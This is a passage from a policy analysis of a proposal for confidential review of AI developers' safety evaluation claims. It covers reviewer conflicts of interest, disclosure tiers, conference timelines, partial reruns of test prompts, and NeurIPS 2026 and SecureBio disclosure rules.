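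The Forum's tiers mainly address misuse. The Forum suggests that evaluators might share private test questions with trusted experts, who can include other AI developers. This may be secure, but it gives more companies a chance to train on the questions. SecureBio's rules are better suited to preventing contamination.

### Objections to confidential review

Every extra person who sees dangerous material could leak it. To reduce this risk, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that an organisation experienced with sensitive material host each review. Panel members would work in its secure environment, could not keep copies and would leave a record of what they opened. This is a good solution for most tests, especially if the host already has the questions.

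It also suggests that restricted claims should be rare. The proposal cites live tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as an example of material too sensitive even for confidential review. But an appendix assigns claims about such help to government institutes with the right expertise. If those institutes can review the tests safely, developers have little excuse for using the restricted tier.

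The small number of qualified reviewers is a harder problem, because many of them have worked with the companies they would assess. The proposal would require panel members to withdraw from a case if they had written a paper with one of the authors in the past five years or received funding from the company in the past two. Its main text allows only academics and staff of national AI safety institutes to serve, but its appendix also allows evaluators such as METR if no single developer supplies most of their funding.

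These rules do not cover an evaluator that takes no money but hopes for early access to a company's next model. Excluding everyone in that position would leave few experts, so it may be better to publish each panel member's dealings with developers. The proposal would also hide the authors' identities from the panel, which seems unrealistic if the panel can use the checkpoint. Few companies could have trained it, and prompting the model may reveal its developer.

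Companies can avoid the process by not submitting their claims to a conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that peer review gives research a legitimacy that companies want and regulators recognise. This may be true of a new safety method, but it is a weak answer for release decisions, because OpenAI and Anthropic announced their threshold decisions on GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 in their own reports.

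Conferences are also slow. NeurIPS set a 6 May deadline for 2026 papers and scheduled decisions for 24 September, 20 weeks later. Anthropic published the Mythos 5.1 system card in September and released Mythos 5.2 in November, so a panel on that timetable could easily be judging a model the company had already replaced. But the tiers don't depend on a conference, and a government institute could apply them to a model report before release.

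Finally, a confidential review is not a reproduction, because the panel's rules do not require it to rerun anything. The estimated workload is 40 to 60 hours per paper for the whole panel, or roughly 6 to 12 hours per member. That is enough time to find unclear marking rules or a missing checkpoint, but probably not to develop better prompts.

A partial rerun would be a reasonable compromise, since the panel would already have access to the model. After the authors submit their results, the panel could choose 200 of the 2,400 prompts at random, run them on the checkpoint and have people mark the answers. The score would have a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a large mistake. But the rerun would not show whether the authors' prompts were too weak.

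### What NeurIPS and others have adopted

NeurIPS's rules for 2026 include none of the proposed system. None of the 16 questions on the NeurIPS checklist is about a claim inventory or a disclosure tier. The closest is about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The proposal appeared in the same month as the submission deadline, so its absence from the rules does not mean that NeurIPS rejected it. The 2027 rules will be a better indication of NeurIPS's position.

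Some existing rules would have to change. The NeurIPS (2026) call for papers on evaluations and datasets requires authors to make data and code available to all reviewers at submission and to the public by the deadline for final versions. In answers published in April, NeurIPS (2026) says that authors may keep some test questions private to avoid contamination, but the public part of the dataset must be the paper's main contribution. Authors can also restrict access to sensitive data, such as medical records, if a large section of the public can apply and get access quickly. A test containing dangerous biological information could hardly meet that condition.

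Authors can withhold code, if they justify doing so, when their paper's main contribution is an analysis of an evaluation rather than a new dataset or tool. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to consider whether such a paper contains enough detail to assess its claims without the code, and warns that the paper may be rejected if it doesn't.

Independent evaluators have gone further in practice. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. The standard covers access, conflicts of interest and the handling of sensitive information. Under SecureBio's version of these rules, a developer can ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but can't remove results for being unfavourable. SecureBio also states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions, which helps readers who can't see what was removed. But these rules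 bind only the evaluator, so a developer can still justify a release with evidence that no outsider has examined.
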